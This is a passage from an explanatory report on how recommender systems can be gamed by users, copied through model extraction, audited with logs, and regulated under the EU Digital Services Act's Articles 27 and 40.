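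The paper also explains mathematically why a coordinated attempt could work. Suppose 100 users like only a bestseller and 16 like only a niche novel, and each gives their favourite a rating of 1. The recommender looks for patterns in the ratings, but it has explored too little to learn the weak ones. When two groups share no tastes, the strength of each pattern (its *singular value*) is the square root of the group's size, which is 10 for the bestseller and 4 for the novel. If the recommender can learn only patterns stronger than 4.5, it does not learn the second group's taste and recommends the bestseller to everyone.

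If 50 of the bestseller's fans also give the novel a rating of 0.5, the weaker pattern's strength rises to 4.54, which is just enough for the 16 users to get the novel. The 50 fans still get the bestseller because they rated it higher. But if all 100 fans rated the novel this way, the strength would fall to about 3.5, because the two groups would be harder to tell apart.

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on reading histories from Goodreads, a site where people record and rate books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books from 2015. Then they altered the histories of 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books, adding to each history one of ten little-read target books and one, three or seven older books by target authors. Without these additions, the model mostly recommended popular books to readers with niche tastes. They found that the additions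 could significantly improve recommendations for the targeted niche readers, with very little loss of overall accuracy.

It is hard to imagine 80% of any large group cooperating like this, so the experiment is weak evidence about a campaign of ordinary size, but it does show that gaming can improve a feed. The paper also proves that, under common assumptions, such a campaign benefits the platform. When a system counts interactions as reward, extra interactions raise that reward, even if users mean them as a protest.

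### Copying a policy

A rival with a log of another system's choices can train its own system to imitate them without knowing any rewards, and this might take little data. In the film-rating test by Xu, Shen and colleagues, a rule fitted to about 100 choices earned an average reward of 0.187, compared with 0.193 for the original. Random picks would have averaged at most 0.1, because no more than one of the ten films on offer could earn a reward. The copy therefore achieved at least about 94% of the original's improvement over chance.

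This would be a poor result for an audit, because nearly a quarter of the choices were wrong and the individual weights might be too. It would probably still be very useful to a rival.

Copying a live platform would be much harder. The copier in that test had all ten candidates for each choice and the 50 numbers describing each user and film. A real rival sees what the system picks but not the candidate set, which on X contains well over a thousand posts. It can get more data by setting up accounts with invented histories and recording what the platform recommends to each, then train a model on those recommendations. This technique is called *model extraction*. Morosini and colleagues' audit of X showed that collecting the data is feasible.

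A copy also inherits the original's mistakes. It will go out of date as new items arrive unless the rival keeps collecting choices or starts learning from its own users.

### How a platform might respond

The simplest response to gaming is to change the weights, but a small change may not be enough. After X cut the reply weight, a reply was still worth 10 times as much as a like, so the creator in the earlier example would have kept asking questions. Cutting it to below 4 times the like weight would have stopped them, but it would also have pushed down posts that started real conversations. If the platform can recognise posts that fish for replies, denying credit only to those does less harm to other posts.

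A platform can also switch to a signal that people don't know about. In an example from Cen and colleagues, a social network notices that users are selective with the "like" button and starts measuring how long they pause on each post. Once users find out, they become careful about how they scroll. Waiting longer to learn from new data is unlikely to help either, according to the paper, because users think about whether a click will affect their feed but not much about when.

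Adding randomness gives only limited protection against gaming. If the app drew a new reply weight every morning, anywhere from 5 to 15 times the weight of a like, asking a question to attract replies would still help the creator every day. Adding randomness to the choice of posts would make the weights harder to estimate, but anyone with enough posts could average out the noise.

A platform could deliberately make inference fail, for example by treating accounts it suspects of belonging to auditors differently from the rest. Comparing data collected by independent methods would make this harder to hide.

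Cen and colleagues argue for removing users' reason to game the system. They call a platform *κ-trustworthy* if its algorithm gives users no incentive to behave strategically and guarantees them an average benefit of at least κ. They suggest offering users a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback. For example, someone who can turn gossip off doesn't need to skip gossip videos they enjoy to avoid being shown more. This wouldn't do much to stop creators from gaming the system, because they compete with each other for places in the feed however well the platform treats its users.

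### Whether disclosure makes gaming worse

The best argument for secrecy is that a signal such as replies is useful only while people reply for their own reasons. If the platform publishes the signal's weight, every creator learns at once that soliciting replies works. Creators who would rather not do this may then have to, because their competitors are doing it. Replies then become less informative, and the platform has to find another signal.

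However, secrecy mostly hides the objective from people who can't run large experiments. Suppose ending with a question raises the share of posts that reach a wide audience from 10% to 15%. A marketing agency that tries 1,000 posts of each kind will almost certainly notice, because the standard error on the difference is about 1.5 percentage points. A hobbyist who tries 20 of each has a standard error of about 10 points, which is too large to detect the difference reliably. Publishing the objective's weights would help the public, and it would help the hobbyist much more than the agency.

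X's release of its weights doesn't settle whether publishing them encourages gaming. The reply weight had been public since 2023, so the August 2026 release can't explain the later measure against reply-fishing. On balance, it seems reasonable to publish which responses count and roughly how much, since large creators can work that out anyway. This reasoning doesn't extend to rules for detecting spam, which are harder to learn by experiment and lose much of their value once spammers know them.

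### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, takes a middle course. Its strictest rules apply to services that reach at least 10% of the EU population each month. The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must give the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters. The article doesn't require platforms to publish code, numerical weights or the reward that a model is trained on. A platform could truthfully write that it recommends videos similar to those a user has watched, whether the reward is watch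 time, advertising revenue or both.

*Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) compares independent advice with fifteen other objectives that might lead a platform to depart from it, including commercial, strategic and political ones. An auditor could use this list to choose which objectives to test against a log. The list also shows how many different objectives could be consistent with a short statement of criteria.

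Enforcement of Article 27 hasn't gone far. *The Commission takes the lead*, an overview by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, reports that AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025 that covered the transparency of its recommender, among other things. It also reports that the European Commission opened an investigation of the fashion retailer Shein in February 2026 that includes the same issue. The Commission's list, updated on 6 November 2026, also shows an investigation of X's recommender systems opened in January. The list contains three fines, for X, Temu and AliExpress, none mainly about Article 27.

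Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. The first covers data that is already public, such as posts and their like counts. The second lets researchers approved by a national regulator, known as *vetted researchers*, request data that isn't public. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for the second route, and these rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) notes that requests can cover how a platform's recommendations and algorithms operate.

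A request has to serve research on systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, or on what platforms do about them, so curiosity about an objective isn't enough. Platforms can object, for instance to protect trade secrets or the security of their service. Tech Policy Press points out that researchers and regulators have little opportunity to check such an objection, partly because a platform's inventory of its data doesn't have to be complete.

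The Commission's one fine involving Article 40 was for €120 million, imposed on X in December 2025, partly for giving researchers too little access to public data. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the plan that followed in July. X agreed to process applications faster, provide free access and stop using its terms to forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. It has six months to make these changes and must then submit an audit. A board of national regulators had judged the plan as a whole insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. X is trying to have the fine overturned, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the case on X's side.

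### Whether the data would be good enough

The table applies the eight checks for a useful dataset to the two Article 40 routes and to viewing histories that users request from a platform and donate, as TikTok users did for Vombatkere and colleagues. The last column describes what a platform could plausibly supply if a regulator approved the request.

| Check | Public data | Donated histories | Vetted access |
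|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | No | Yes, for volunteers | Yes |
| Candidate set | No | No | Only if the platform stored it |
| Propensities | No | No | Only if the platform stored them |
| Screen position | No | Order of videos, in a feed like TikTok's | Yes |
| Time stamps | Time of posting | Yes | Yes |
| Dates of policy updates | Only if announced | No | Yes |
| Random slice | No | No | Only if the platform shows random items |
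| Features the system saw | No | No | Perhaps, but objections are likely |

Public data fails almost every check, because a list of posts and likes doesn't show who saw what. X's concessions therefore do little for this kind of research, though they help other kinds. Vetted access could in principle pass all eight checks, but the information that matters most for inferring an objective is what a platform is least likely to have kept or most likely to call a trade secret. A researcher could improve the odds of getting it by asking the platform to record candidate sets and propensities for a small sample of future recommendation requests, though Article 40 doesn't clearly oblige a platform to create data it doesn't have.

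Data protection law, however, limits auditors' access to logs, since even a log without names may identify people. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, states that the data requested must be limited in scope, and necessary and proportionate to the research. This matters beyond Ireland because Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube all have their EU base there. An auditor will struggle to meet that standard with a request for every feature and every impression for a million users, but has a better case when asking for a month of data on 10,000 users, analysed on the platform's secure computers. Tech Policy Press also raises the concern that personal data could leave the EU, since the definition of a research institution doesn't restrict where the institution is based.

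Terms of service limit research that doesn't go through the platform. X's promise applies to eligible researchers who scrape public data. It doesn't obviously cover a team that runs automated accounts that like posts and follow people, and it gives creators and rivals no new rights.

The DSA obliges the largest platforms to explain their algorithms to regulators. Regulators could therefore ask a platform directly what its recommender's reward is and check the answer against a log, which is easier than inferring the reward from the log alone.

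### Checking what platforms say about themselves

An auditor can test some statements without inferring an objective. The largest platforms must publish yearly assessments of the risks their services create. Scott and Jahangir built a searchable library of these reports, and they caution that the reports don't establish whether users are safe. For example, TikTok says in its 2026 report that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but the total number of AI-generated videos is unclear.

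TikTok's 2025 report describes "dispersion models" that avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that might become harmful through repetition, a claim that could be checked against a log. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the report doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates. The report cites removals of videos that broke the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges as evidence that the remaining risk is only medium. But the dispersion models deal with videos that TikTok allows, so the number of removals doesn't show whether the models work.

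With donated histories and labels for each video's theme, an auditor can test whether TikTok's models spread out videos on the same theme. Suppose 20 of a user's 100 videos are about sadness. In a random order, a video about sadness would be followed by another one 19% of the time. If the real figure is 5%, the models are spreading these videos out, and if it is 40%, they aren't doing so effectively. The auditor should also track the total number of these videos, because TikTok could space them perfectly while their number doubled, and the European Commission is concerned with repeated exposure as a whole. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, a provisional finding published on 6 November 2026, objects that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends.

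In May 2026, the European Commission fined Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, €200 million over a risk assessment that relied on general information about online shopping. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) says that Temu should have examined, among other things, whether its recommender amplified illegal products. The Commission had evidence from test purchases, in which many chargers failed basic safety tests. A log of impressions would have shown whether the recommender amplified illegal products. If they made up 1% of listings and 3% of recommendations, for example, the recommender was amplifying them, though perhaps only because their low prices attracted clicks.
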